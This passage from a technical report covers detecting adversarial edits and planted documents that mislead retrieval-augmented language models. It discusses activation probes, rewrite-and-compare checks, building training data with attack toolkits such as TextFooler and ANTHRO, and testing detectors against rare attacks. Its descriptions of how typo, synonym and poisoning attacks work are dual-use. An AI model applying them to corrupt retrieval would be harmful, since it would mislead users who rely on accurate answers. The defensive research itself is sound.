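The bigger obstacle for this report is that the planted documents contained false claims. Levi suggests that a few planted documents contradict the clean ones and make the generator less certain, while a larger number change what the summary contains. Typos and synonyms on the clinic page would do neither if the generator still read the page correctly. If they did mislead it, the error might affect only one detail, such as which doctor came first, and a summary might omit it. Levi names the typo attack by Cho and colleagues as one to test in future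 work.

### What a typo does to hidden activations

If typos chosen to mislead a model affected its activations differently from ordinary typos, a detector might not need to compare answers. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how ordinary typos change activations in three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each of 100 prompts, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, then compared the activations with those for the correctly spelled prompt.

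They measured the difference as an angle. If $x$ is the list of activations at some token and $x'$ is the list after the typo, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{x\cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}.$$

At the misspelled token, the activations turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, but their size hardly changed. For comparison, the activations at the end of two entirely different prompts were about 35 degrees apart in Llama.

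The angle dropped below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens after the typo. A second typo later in the prompt caused a new spike there. David and colleagues used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so these figures don't cover misspellings that split a word into more tokens, as "doctro" does.

The angle can be large even when the model hasn't misread anything. In one example, the typo turned "France" into "Crance" in a question about the country's capital. The activations at the end of the question shifted by 44 degrees, but Llama recognized the mistake and answered "Paris".

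David and colleagues studied only ordinary typos, so it is still unclear whether typos chosen to mislead a model look different. They may differ later in the text, because an edit that changes the answer must affect the activations from which the model produces it. The effect could still fade quickly between the typo and the answer, since a language model can draw directly on the misspelled word from any later position. A detector might therefore work better if it checked the point where the answer begins rather than the typo and its neighbours.

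An accidental typo that changes the model's answer must also change its activations. Measuring activations might therefore distinguish harmful typos from harmless ones without distinguishing deliberate typos from accidental ones. An experiment could test this by making two versions of each document with the same number and type of typos, one with typos chosen at random and the other with typos chosen by an attack. If the activations still differed between random and attack-chosen typos that had changed the answer, they would contain information about how the typos were chosen that the answers don't.

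These angles are also hard to use in practice because measuring one requires the activations for the clean text. A spell-checker could supply a corrected version, but only by finding the typo itself. A detector could instead learn what normal activations look like, as RDE does for classifiers, and flag unusual ones. Its results would depend heavily on where it reads the activations, since it might flag every typo at the misspelled word but miss nearly all of them ten tokens later.

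An experiment with a different sort of detector shows how much it matters where the detector reads the model's activations. David and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to recognize malicious requests from the activations at the end of a user's message. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of them. After an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as typos and changed punctuation, it caught 85.4%. When they added about 30 fixed tokens after the message and trained the probe to read at the end of those, it caught 98.7% of the edited requests. This method helps a detector that should ignore typos, but a detector that looks for harmful typos would have to keep the information the method removes.

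### Rewriting the document and comparing answers

Another option is to undo possible edits without locating them first:

1. Have a language model rewrite the document in plain, correctly spelled prose while keeping every fact.
2. Have the generator answer the same question from each version.
3. Flag the document if the two answers differ in meaning.

Rewriting could handle typos, unusual synonyms and changes of style with one procedure. Once rewritten, all three edited versions of the clinic page should look much like the original. If the generator answers "Paul Lind" from the published page and "Anna Reyes" from the rewritten one, the wording of the page has affected the answer.

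MLMD, the detector by Zhang and colleagues that hides words and has a language model fill them in, applies a similar idea to classifiers. A language model trained on ordinary text should pull an edited text back towards ordinary language but leave a clean one mostly unchanged. A final classifier then detects edits from differences in how the target model responds. Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on four target models against four attacks, two of which alter characters. Its best detection accuracy was 98.4% on news items, 96.7% on full film reviews and 90.1% on short ones. The results are encouraging for typos, which the RTD-Guard experiments left out, but these figures are the best cases, and refilling single words changes a text much less than rewriting a page.

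The main risk with rewriting is false alarms, because answers can change whenever the wording of the input does. Often only the phrasing of the answer changes, so the detector has to compare meanings. But some answers will change in meaning, as the medical advice did when Gourabathina and colleagues added exclamation marks to patients' messages. Rewriting an excited but honest message in plain prose could also change the advice, and the detector would then flag a message nobody had tampered with.

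An operator can estimate how often answers change without any tampering by rewriting documents known to be clean and comparing the answers before and after. Asking the same question twice without rewriting the document would show how much of that variation comes from the generator's randomness. The detector could then flag a document only when the answers disagree across several rewrites, though this would require more runs.

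Rewriting can also miss attacks. If the rewriting model misreads the page in the same way as the generator, the rewrite may explicitly name Paul Lind as the first doctor, and both versions will lead to the same wrong answer. Using a different model for the rewrite would reduce this risk, but models can share weaknesses.

Comparing answers would probably also miss edits that mainly mislead the retriever, as the word swaps by Song and colleagues seem to do. A faithful rewrite would keep the document's content, so the answer might stay the same. For such attacks, the operator should compare the relevance scores of the two versions. If a page ranks second for a question as published but sixtieth after a faithful rewrite, its high rank came mostly from its wording. An honest page that uses the same words as the question could show a similar drop, so this check would need its own measurements on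 clean documents.

Finally, the method needs questions about each document. A language model could generate them, such as who the clinic's first doctor was and when the clinic opened, but they might not trigger an edit designed for one particular wording. So rewrite-and-compare is better suited to checking a single answer, when the system already has the user's exact question.

### Asking a language model directly

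The simplest approach is to show a language model the document and ask whether someone has edited it to mislead a model. This needs only one run and no access to the target model. But models often report errors in texts that have none. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) found this with statements about customs rules in Bangladesh.

Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 498 statements. About half of the statements contained one altered detail, such as a percentage or a date. The models had to say whether each statement was accurate and, if it wasn't, identify and correct the error. The amount of source text given to the models varied. The table shows the averages.

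| Source text available | Altered statements flagged | Accurate statements flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.9% | 69.2% |
| About ten retrieved clauses | 93.9% | 30.7% |
| Full source documents | 91.4% | 35.8% |

Without a source, the models flagged most statements, both altered and accurate. Their average accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 51.6% for flagging everything. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 92.2% of the altered statements but also flagged 74.7% of the accurate ones. Giving the models the source text helped a great deal, mostly by reducing false alarms, but they still flagged almost a third of the accurate statements.

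The models also made slightly more false alarms with the full documents than with the retrieved clauses. Sobhani and colleagues suggest that a longer text has more passages that can seem to contradict a correct statement. Individual models differed from the average. With retrieved clauses, GLM-4.6 flagged only 13.7% of the accurate statements but missed about a quarter of the altered ones.

A correct flag often came with a wrong explanation. With retrieved clauses, the models flagged 94% of the altered statements but scored only 58% on average for identifying and correcting the error. In one case without source text, the statement said officers may check 10% of passengers at random, instead of 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the statement but blamed its date, which was correct. An operator who relied on such explanations could change the wrong part of a document.

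The alterations in these experiments changed the facts, so a model with the right source can find a changed percentage by comparing the two texts. The same comparison should find no conflict if an adversarial edit preserves the meaning, so the high detection rates don't carry over to such edits. The false alarms are more relevant because they show that a model asked to look for a problem may report one that isn't there. We would need a separate test to measure how often that happens with a question about misleading edits, since the wording of the question and the length of the text would both be different.

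Asking a language model about edits also has difficulties. The model can identify a misspelling but can't determine from the page whether it was deliberate. It may also misread the page in the same way as the model it is meant to protect.

Language models seem more reliable at the narrower job of deciding whether an answer agrees with a reference. For the written answers in their benchmark, Sobhani and colleagues had three models compare each answer with the correct one and took a majority vote. Two customs experts reviewed these decisions and scored them 94 out of 100 on average. In rewrite-and-compare, a language model could likewise decide whether "Anna Reyes" and "It was Dr Reyes" name the same person, without guessing why anyone edited the page.

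## Building the training data

Detectors such as DISP and WDR learn from examples, so somebody has to supply documents with adversarial edits (positives) and documents without them (negatives). Even a detector that trains without attacks, such as RDE, needs both kinds before anyone can measure its error rates. For a RAG system, a developer could build the collection like this:

1. Collect documents, and write several questions that each document answers.
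2. Run attacks on the documents to make edited versions, and keep the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.
3. Have people check that each edited version still gives readers the same information.
4. Have every target model answer every question from every version, several times, and record the answers.
5. Add versions with ordinary edits as negatives, and record the models' answers to those too.
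6. Split the collection into training and test sets, with all versions of a document on the same side.

The collection then covers all four combinations of origin and effect in the earlier table, so the developer can label documents by effect, intent or both.

The models shouldn't be able to answer the questions from memory, because an edited page might not mislead a model that already knows the answer. In *RAGStress*, five models answered 42 to 87% of the exam questions correctly without any documents. Models are less likely to know obscure facts, such as the name of a village clinic's first doctor, and the developer can check by asking each model the question without the page.

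### Sources of adversarial edits

The most convenient source of training data is an attack toolkit, a software library of ready-made attacks. The user supplies texts and a target model, and the toolkit searches for edits that change the model's output. Yoo and colleagues made their benchmark with a toolkit called TextAttack.

These searches differ in how many times they run the target model. Morris and colleagues compared two of them on short film reviews, with the same limits on which words could replace which. TextFooler's search, which replaces one word at a time, ran the model 77 times per review on average and succeeded 91% of the time. A genetic search, which recombines promising versions, ran it about 3,200 times per review and succeeded 95% of the time. At those rates, 5,000 texts would take about 385,000 runs with TextFooler's search and 16 million with the genetic search.

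Toolkits also generate misspellings by rule, but people seldom write these misspellings themselves. In news comments, Le and colleagues found 56% of the spellings from their own attack, ANTHRO, but only 7% of those from TextBugger, which imitates typos, and 0.3% of those from DeepWordBug, which swaps in look-alike characters.

ANTHRO does better because it collects its spellings from people:

1. Gather about 18 million texts, mostly from collections of hateful or toxic comments.
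2. Give every word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first two letters and turns the later consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" both become DE5263.
3. To find variants of a word, look up the other words with the same code and keep those that are at most one letter away.

Human judges more often chose ANTHRO's texts over TextBugger's as closer to the original meaning and as more likely to be a person's writing. They found "stuupid" a more genuine typo than "sutpid", for example. (I wouldn't rely on their intuition there, since swapping two letters is a very common slip.)

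The method can also pair words that sound alike but have different meanings. "Desert" and "dessert" should get the same code and are one letter apart, so a developer would still need to check that paired words mean the same thing. Le and colleagues chose not to publish the full dictionary, to limit misuse, and offer access case by case. A developer who can't get access would have to collect the spellings again. The sound code also works only for English.

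Language models can write edits that neither method produces, such as paraphrases and changes of tone, and they are fast. For RAGStress, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, wrote twelve altered versions of each of 14,042 documents. But because one model wrote all the altered versions, they may share its phrasing, and a detector could learn to recognize Haiku's style instead of the alterations. Using several models helps, as does having the same models write some of the ordinary edits, so that their style appears in both classes.

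Hiring people to write the attacks seems to improve them only modestly. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had crowdworkers mislead a classifier by swapping words, and compared their texts with those from four automated attacks. The crowdworkers' texts had fewer grammatical errors than most of the automated ones, but were about as natural overall. Perhaps this is because it's hard to change a classifier's prediction one word at a time and still write well.

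### How many generated edits keep the meaning

Attacks usually check their edits with software, but people reject many of the edits that pass. In the largest of the human studies here, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people judged short reviews of films and businesses. Some reviews were unedited, and nine word-level attacks had altered the others, all of which had misled a classifier. The participants said whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. They also compared edited reviews with the originals and rated whether the meaning survived, on a scale of 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") and 4 ("yes").

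| Attack | How it works | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IGA | Evolves the text | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Replaces words greedily | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Replaces words greedily | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Evolves the text | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Replaces words greedily | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
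| BERT-Attack | Language model proposes words | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | Evolves the text | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Language model proposes words | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine | | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unedited reviews | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Readers mislabeled 28% of the edited reviews and 11% of the unedited ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate on edited reviews.

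The results for BAE and CLARE are close to what readers would get by guessing. A word proposed by a language model can fit the sentence perfectly and still reverse the opinion, as when "dull" replaces "playful" in "a playful romantic comedy". This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that perplexity and FGWS do worst against BAE, because some of the BAE texts they missed may be normal reviews that express a different opinion. A detector trained with such texts labeled as attacks could learn to flag honest negative reviews.

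A RAG system has to get particular facts right, so it isn't enough for an edited text to keep its label. Reviews edited by TextFooler kept their label about as often as unedited ones, but their average score for meaning was halfway between "somehow" and "almost". None of the nine attacks averaged as high as "almost". The study was limited to reviews of at most 50 words, and its participants saw heavily edited reviews as often as lightly edited ones. The number of edits made no clear difference to the labels, but heavier editing made readers more suspicious and lowered the scores for meaning. An attack that usually makes few edits would therefore arouse suspicion less often than the study found.

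Smaller studies can give a rosier picture. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced the attack of that name, three people labelled 100 edited film reviews, and the majority label was right for 85% of them, compared with 71% in the larger study. Much of that gap could come from the voting. If each reader is right 71% of the time and they err independently, the majority of three is right with probability

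$$0.71^3+3\times0.71^2\times0.29\approx0.80.$$

Voting is a sensible way to find the most likely label, but it doesn't show how often a single reader gets the wrong impression. That rate matters because most documents have one reader at a time.

Stricter automatic checks improve the quality of the edits but leave very little data. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with a stricter version, TF-adj, on 9,595 short film reviews. Judges scored TF-adj's edits 4.18 out of 5 for preserving meaning, compared with 3.37 for TextFooler, but TF-adj produced only 825 successful attacks, compared with 7,382. At TF-adj's yield, a developer who wants 5,000 positive examples needs about 58,000 source texts. On another set of short reviews, Yoo and colleagues got about 80 successes from 1,700 texts with TF-adj, too few to include in their benchmark.

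Morris and colleagues also removed TF-adj's checks one at a time. Removing the grammar check hardly changed success rates, but removing the minimum similarity between the old word and the new one raised them from 5–14% to 53–87%. Most of TextFooler's apparent success against BERT therefore came from replacing words with others that aren't close synonyms.

For documents, the reading test suggested earlier would be safer than ratings. Each version needs a separate group of readers, so that nobody remembers answers from the other version. The test also needs some questions about details the attack didn't target. The developer then discards any edited version that changes an answer.

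### Sources of ordinary edits

If the negatives are all clean text, a detector can succeed by flagging every document with a mistake in it. The negatives therefore need mistakes and rewordings of their own, preferably real ones:

- Typo corpora pair misspelled text with corrections, so they show which slips people make and in which words.
- Edit histories, such as Wikipedia's, contain typos in their original places along with honest rewording. Somebody has to remove the vandalism and the changes of fact.
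- Scanned documents contain errors that no typist would make, such as "modem" for "modern" or "l962" for "1962".
- Second-language writing contains sincere but unusual word choices, such as "do a mistake", and grammatical slips.

Second-language writing may matter most, because word-swapping attacks make similar errors. In 3,115 edited texts, Morris and colleagues counted 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates", compared with 20 in the originals. Errors like "they does" rose from 7 to 78. Learners of English often make these errors. Morris and colleagues describe them as errors that people rarely make, but their originals were reviews, probably written mostly by fluent speakers. A detector trained without learners' writing could treat such errors as evidence of an attack and flag honest people's documents.

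Published figures for how often people make typos are only a rough guide. David and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that over 40% of user inputs contain typos or grammatical noise. That figure counts messages rather than words, so it depends on message length. If errors fall on words independently, a 40% share means about one wrong word in 40 for 20-word messages, but about one in 200 for 100-word messages.

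A grammar checker found errors in about half of Cho and colleagues' clean Wikipedia passages. But such programs and human readers can disagree widely. In the study with 378 participants, readers said that 41% of the edited reviews contained new grammatical errors, while LanguageTool, a popular checker, found errors of any kind in only 18%. A developer would do better to have people count the errors in a sample of the documents the detector will screen.

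GARAG misspells a fifth of all words, far more than even the higher of the two estimates, one word in 40. If the positives were like GARAG's and the negatives had typos at natural rates, a detector could separate the classes almost perfectly by counting misspellings, and it would learn nothing about which typos mislead a model.

The remedy is to match the two classes. For each positive, the developer makes a negative with the same number and kind of edits in similar places, but without choosing them for their effect on a model. If a chosen typo falls in a long noun near the answer, so should the ordinary one. Write $m$ for the properties that the developer matches. The aim is

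$$P(m\mid\text{adversarial})=P(m\mid\text{ordinary}),$$

so that a detector which looks only at $m$ does no better than chance. ANTHRO's spellings could serve both classes in this way. An attack would choose some of them to mislead a classifier, and a random draw would supply the others.

Matching throws away some real evidence. If attackers make more typos than ordinary typists, the number of typos is a legitimate clue. Two sets of negatives are therefore useful: a matched set to test whether the detector can recognize chosen edits at all, and a set with natural error rates to choose a threshold for actual use.

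### Shortcuts

A shortcut is an accidental difference between the classes that lets a detector score well without learning the intended task. Zhou and colleagues' detector for EmoRAG, their emoticon attack, probably relies on one. They made the positives by inserting up to eight random emoticons at random places in each of about 760,000 texts from a Wikipedia-based collection. The negatives were another 760,000 texts from the same collection, unchanged. The trained BERT model correctly classified 99.22% of about 7,000 test texts.

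Wikipedia text hardly ever contains emoticons, so the rule "flag anything with an emoticon" would probably score about as well as the detector. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the detector on innocent texts with emoticons, so there's no proof that it learned this rule, but it didn't need a better one to do well on this data. A detector that uses this rule could flag a large share of honest forum posts. Zhou and colleagues cite a figure of over 700 million Facebook messages with emoticons a day.

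They acknowledge a different limitation, that the detector covers emoticons but no other special characters. They say training a separate model for each type of character would take a lot of resources, and they call for a more scalable approach. But covering more types of characters wouldn't remove the shortcut if the negative examples still contained none of them.

If the negatives also contained emoticons, the detector could no longer use an emoticon's presence to identify planted texts, and its accuracy might collapse. A planted text does harm when someone's question contains the same emoticon, and the text alone doesn't show whether anyone will ask such a question. The detector might still recognize planted texts by their other content. A collapse in accuracy would be worth knowing about before anyone deployed the detector.

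Developers can check for shortcuts with little compute by training a very small classifier on crude features, such as length, number of misspellings and number of unusual characters. If it separates the classes well, a larger detector can use the same features, so a high score for the larger one is little evidence that it detects misleading edits.

Splitting document versions at random between the training and test sets creates another shortcut. If each document has five versions and 80% of all versions go to the training set, the chance that a given test version has at least one other version of the same document in the training set is $1-0.2^4$, or 99.8%. A detector could then recognize the document and notice what has changed, which it couldn't do with a new document. To prevent this, the developer can give all versions of a document the same identifier and split by identifier. Each document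 in RAGStress has such a tag, which links it to the exam question behind it. The developer can separately test whether the detector handles an unfamiliar attack by holding out all examples of that attack from training.

### Changed facts and realistic contamination

RAGStress has 182,546 documents with labels for the type and severity of each alteration, but it is not ready-made training data because its four types all change or remove information. They replace the right answer with a wrong one, assert a contradiction, garble a number, or replace the content with filler on the same topic.

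The two types that state a wrong answer lower accuracy the most. DeepSeek R1 answered 99.9% of the questions correctly with clean documents, about 99% with filler, about 95% with garbled numbers, and about 50% with wrong answers in place of right ones. These documents can't serve as examples of adversarial edits because their facts have changed, but they could form a third class, "changed facts", which would help a detector learn to tell a false page from a misleadingly worded one.

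The severity labels also call for caution. Haiku was told to make subtle, moderate or obvious changes, but nobody checked whether people would agree with the result. For wrong answers, each model's accuracy varied by at most three points between the levels. Either the obviousness of such an error has little effect on accuracy, or the labels don't measure it.

RAGStress changes one factor at a time, which makes models easy to compare but doesn't produce a realistic collection. In *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aimed for realism, though their goal was to keep machine-written text out of RAG systems. They found important limitations in both off-the-shelf detectors and detectors fine-tuned directly for the task, so they built training data to resemble the contamination likely in a RAG system. The data combined human-written text with text that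 language models generated in several ways. In their experiments, training on this data reduced the harm that machine-written text did to the RAG system's performance and made that performance more stable over time.

The same principle should apply to adversarial edits. If the likely attack is an altered copy with four or five swapped words, as with ReGENT, the training data should contain many such copies alongside their originals. This is harder to do than with machine-written text, which is common and easy to sample, because real adversarial examples are scarce, as Yoo and colleagues point out. Until someone collects confirmed cases, developers will have to base realistic examples on what they expect attackers to do.

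### What the answers cost and how long they last

Labelling by effect takes a lot of answers. Suppose the collection has 5,000 documents with three questions each, and five versions of every document: the original, one with chosen typos, one with chosen synonyms, one in a chosen style and one with ordinary edits. Four target models answer each question five times:

$$5{,}000\times3\times5\times4\times5=1{,}500{,}000\text{ answers}.$$

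The five repetitions are needed because a generator can answer differently each time. If a model is right 80% of the time on either version, and it answers once per version, it will be right on the original and wrong on the edited version in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. In those cases, the developer will wrongly conclude that the edit caused the error.

With five answers, the developer can use a stricter rule. If $c(d,q)$ is the number of right answers out of five, the edit counts as misleading only if

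$$c(d,q)\geq4\quad\text{and}\quad c(d',q)\leq1.$$

Under the stricter rule, the same model produces a false label in about 0.5% of cases. The collection has 240,000 comparisons between an original and an edited version, so if every model behaved like this one, the rule would cut false labels from about 38,000 to about 1,200. However, the rule also leaves out smaller effects, such as an edit that reduces a model's right answers from five to three.

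RAGStress's 52,500 answers fit within what the paper calls a one-day API budget, and 1.5 million answers would be about 29 times as many. If each document and question total 1,000 tokens, the models would read 1.5 billion tokens, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Reasoning models would cost more because they also generate long outputs. Some of the work can be skipped, because a model that can't answer a question from the original document doesn't need to be tested on the edited versions.

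Checking the meaning may well cost more than collecting the answers. If three people each spend two minutes on every one of the 20,000 edited versions, that is 2,000 hours of work. Participants from a crowdsourcing site in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* earned £9.89 an hour on average, and at that rate the checking would cost about £20,000. Hiring experts or using longer documents would cost more.

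Replacing one of the four models means collecting 375,000 answers again, but the human checks can be reused.

Collecting a new model's answers to the existing edited documents isn't enough to keep the collection current, because those edits were made to mislead older models. If few of them mislead the new model, it may be more robust, or it may have different weaknesses that nobody has searched for. To find out, the developer has to run the attacks again on the new model, and people have to check the new edits. Labels based on intent stay valid, but a detector trained on them may still learn to recognize attacks that no longer work.

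### Extra data for changes of style

Restyled documents also need to be checked for changes in meaning. The attacks in the human studies above swap words, so their results don't show how often a change of tone preserves meaning. Rewriting a page is riskier than swapping words because a model can add or drop information unprompted, as may have happened in the medical experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues. A developer would want a list of the facts on each page, so that readers can check the rewrite for each one and mark anything new.

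Matching also works differently for a restyled page, which has no separate edits to count or place. The negatives have to match it in how much of the wording changed, how long the page became, how formal it is and whether a person or a model rewrote it. Suitable negatives would be honest rewrites, such as a plain-English version of a leaflet or a page adapted for children. The collection needs honest pages in every style that appears among the positives, or the detector will learn to treat a style, such as chatty writing, as a sign of an attack.

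Authorship analysis also needs earlier pages by each writer, on several subjects and for several audiences, so that the detector can learn how much one honest person's style varies.

Each additional style adds 5,000 versions and, with the same questions, models and repetitions, 300,000 answers. Using four styles instead of one would bring the total to 2.4 million answers, not counting the honest rewrites. People should write some of the versions in both classes, because a detector trained only on model-written restyling may miss restyling done by hand.

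## Testing the detector

Published tests of detectors typically use a set of texts that is about half adversarial, and they allow the detector to flag a tenth of the clean ones. Both kinds of text usually come from the sources used to develop the detector. An operator screening real documents can't count on any of these conditions, so a realistic test needs more steps.

| Step | Failure that it exposes |
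| --- | --- |
| Settle the labelling rule, the detector and the threshold before scoring the test documents | The detector works only with a threshold tuned to the test |
| Run the detector on many clean documents from the collection it will screen | False alarms far outnumber real finds |
| Score whole documents as well as single passages | False alarms add up over a long document |
| Keep entire attacks, datasets and target models out of the training data | The detector recognizes familiar sources instead of edits |
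| Count false alarms separately for different writers and kinds of document | The detector flags some people's documents much more often than other people's |
| Have people who know the detector try to defeat it | The detector works only against attackers who don't know about it |

Researchers often relax the first step to compare detectors. To report a true positive rate at a false positive rate of exactly 10%, they have to set the threshold after scoring the clean test texts. Yoo and colleagues tuned one setting of FGWS, the detector that puts common words back, on examples of each attack. Both choices are reasonable in a comparison, but an operator must choose a threshold without examples of future attacks.

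### Rare attacks and false alarms

RTD-Guard, which hides out-of-place words and reruns the classifier, has some of the best results so far. Zhu and colleagues report that it caught 98.1% of the PWWS synonym attacks on news items at a false positive rate of 10%. If an operator got the same rates on a million documents, of which 100 were adversarial, the detector would flag about 98 of the 100 and 99,990 of the other 999,900, so about one flag in 1,020 would be correct.

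In general, if a share $\pi$ of the documents is adversarial, the true positive rate is $T$ and the false positive rate is $F$, then the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$P=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

The next table keeps the true positive rate at 98.1% and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
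| 10% | 98 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 50% |

The lower rows are optimistic because a stricter threshold would also catch fewer adversarial documents. The 98.1% was measured at a false positive rate of 10%, so it doesn't show how many attacks the detector would catch at 0.1%.

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, and the real share could be much lower. In the ReGENT experiment on factual questions, one altered document was enough to attack a collection of 8.8 million. A detector with a 10% false positive rate would raise 880,000 false alarms on that collection for one correct flag.

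In a test set that is half adversarial, the same detector with the same threshold has a precision of 91%. AUC and the true positive rate don't depend on the share of adversarial documents, so neither gives any warning of the difference. The F1 score does, because it combines precision with the true positive rate:

$$F_1=\frac{2PT}{P+T}.$$

Yoo and colleagues' detector, RDE, had an F1 score of 95.0% against one attack on film reviews when half the texts were adversarial. When about one in ten was adversarial, the score fell to 73.7%, although RDE still caught 98.8% of the adversarial texts. The F1 score in the RTD-Guard example would be 0.2% if 100 documents in a million were adversarial.

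Someone also has to review the flagged documents. Rusert paid three people $20 each to judge whether 120 texts had been altered by an attack, or about 17 cents per text. At that rate, paying one person to review all 100,088 flagged documents would cost about $16,700, or $170 for each adversarial document. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the review would cost about $180 in total. Longer documents would take more time and cost more.

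Reviewers can also reject correct alarms. Rusert's annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict. Their majority view matched the detector's verdict for 87% of the untouched texts but only 67% of the texts altered by PWWS. The detector can be wrong too, so these figures don't measure the annotators' accuracy. But if the detector was right about more than 67% of the altered texts, the annotators must have overruled some correct verdicts. A test of a system that relies on human review should therefore include the reviewers.

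Running the detector where adversarial documents are more common can improve precision. An attacker wants the system to retrieve the edited document, so adversarial documents may be more common among retrieved documents than in the whole collection. If one retrieved document in 1,000 were adversarial, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give about as many correct flags as false ones.

### Long documents

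Many detectors score a limited stretch of text at a time, so an operator may split a document into passages and flag the document if any passage scores above the threshold. Each passage is then another chance for a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1% per passage and 20 independent passages, the rate per document is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{20}\approx18\%.$$

In a million clean documents of that length, the detector would flag about 182,000. To flag only 1% of them, it would need to flag no more than about 0.05% of clean passages.

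Passages from one document are rarely independent because they have the same author, subject and layout. A page full of unusual names may trigger several false alarms while a plain page triggers none. This clustering lowers the share of documents with at least one false alarm. If the alarms always fell in the same few documents, only 1% of documents would have any. The operator therefore has to measure the rate on whole documents instead of calculating it from the rate per passage.

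Long documents can also inflate the true positive rate. A detector that flags 1% of passages, whether or not they have been edited, would flag 18% of adversarial documents with 20 passages. The tester can catch this by also recording whether the detector flagged the passage that contains the edit.

### How many clean documents to test

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use, and a small test says little about how often. If the true false positive rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent clean documents is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out rates of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs

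$$(1-p)^n\leq0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\geq\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

That means about 300 documents without a false alarm for a limit of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

The existing tests are much smaller. Rusert used at most 1,000 clean texts from each collection, so even if none raised a false alarm, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%. Yoo and colleagues limited each test to about 2,000 clean texts. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean two false alarms, so a threshold set at that rate would depend on which two texts happened to score highest. Levi, whose detector compares summaries of retrieved documents, had at most ten clean combinations of documents per question. If a test on ten new combinations raised no alarms, the false positive rate could still be as high as 26%.

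A detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its actual false positive rate is 0.01%, it will process 30,000 documents without a false alarm only 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.001%, it will pass 74% of the time. To allow one false alarm under the same limit, a tester needs about 47,000 documents.

The documents also have to be independent. Thirty thousand passages from 1,500 reports provide at most 1,500 independent documents, and five versions each of 6,000 pages provide at most 6,000.

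A large collection that seems clean may contain some attacks. If 100 documents in a million are adversarial, a random sample of 30,000 will contain about three. If a detector flags them, the test will wrongly count them as false alarms. Someone should therefore examine every alarm before counting it as false, comparing the document with earlier versions where they exist.

### Unfamiliar attacks, datasets and target models

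A tester who holds out an attack also has to leave closely related attacks out of the training data. For example, TF-adj is a stricter version of TextFooler, so training a detector on TextFooler's edits exposes it to edits very similar to TF-adj's.

RDE trains only on clean text, not on examples of attacks, but its developers designed and tested it mainly for word swaps. Its AUC against word swaps was 0.94 to 0.99 on full film reviews and news items. When Yoo and colleagues tried it on an attack that changes characters, its AUC was 0.91 to 0.93, an encouragingly modest drop.

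Text length made a bigger difference. At a false positive rate of 10%, RDE caught 88 to 99% of the attacks on full film reviews but only 48 to 74% of those on short ones. An operator who read only the results for full reviews would greatly overestimate how well RDE works on headlines or brief comments.

#### Leaving out a dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how much a detector can owe to familiar sources. His detectors look for malicious prompts, such as harmful requests and hidden instructions, and not for adversarial edits. The testing problem is the same, though, and his method works for any detector with several datasets $D_1,\dots,D_K$:

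1. Choose one dataset, $D_i$, and train the detector on all the others.
2. Test it on $D_i$.
3. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

Fomin trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. With random splits, where each dataset supplied both training and test texts, the AUC was 0.996. When he held out one dataset at a time for testing, it was 0.912. Across four language models, holding out a dataset lowered the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

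The main reason seems to be that the detector can learn where a text came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing any of these sources was enough to give the right label. A separate classifier trained to name the source got it right up to 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the full explanation, because five of the datasets with both kinds of text also had an average gap of 12.5 points.

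Fomin also offers a way to find the features responsible. Let $w_j$ be the weight that a linear classifier gives feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If the weight for the feature "contains an emoticon" is 2.0 with all the data and 0.2 without one dataset, the feature's retention is 0.1, so most of its influence comes from that dataset. Across language models, 28 to 44% of the most influential features depended on particular datasets in this way.

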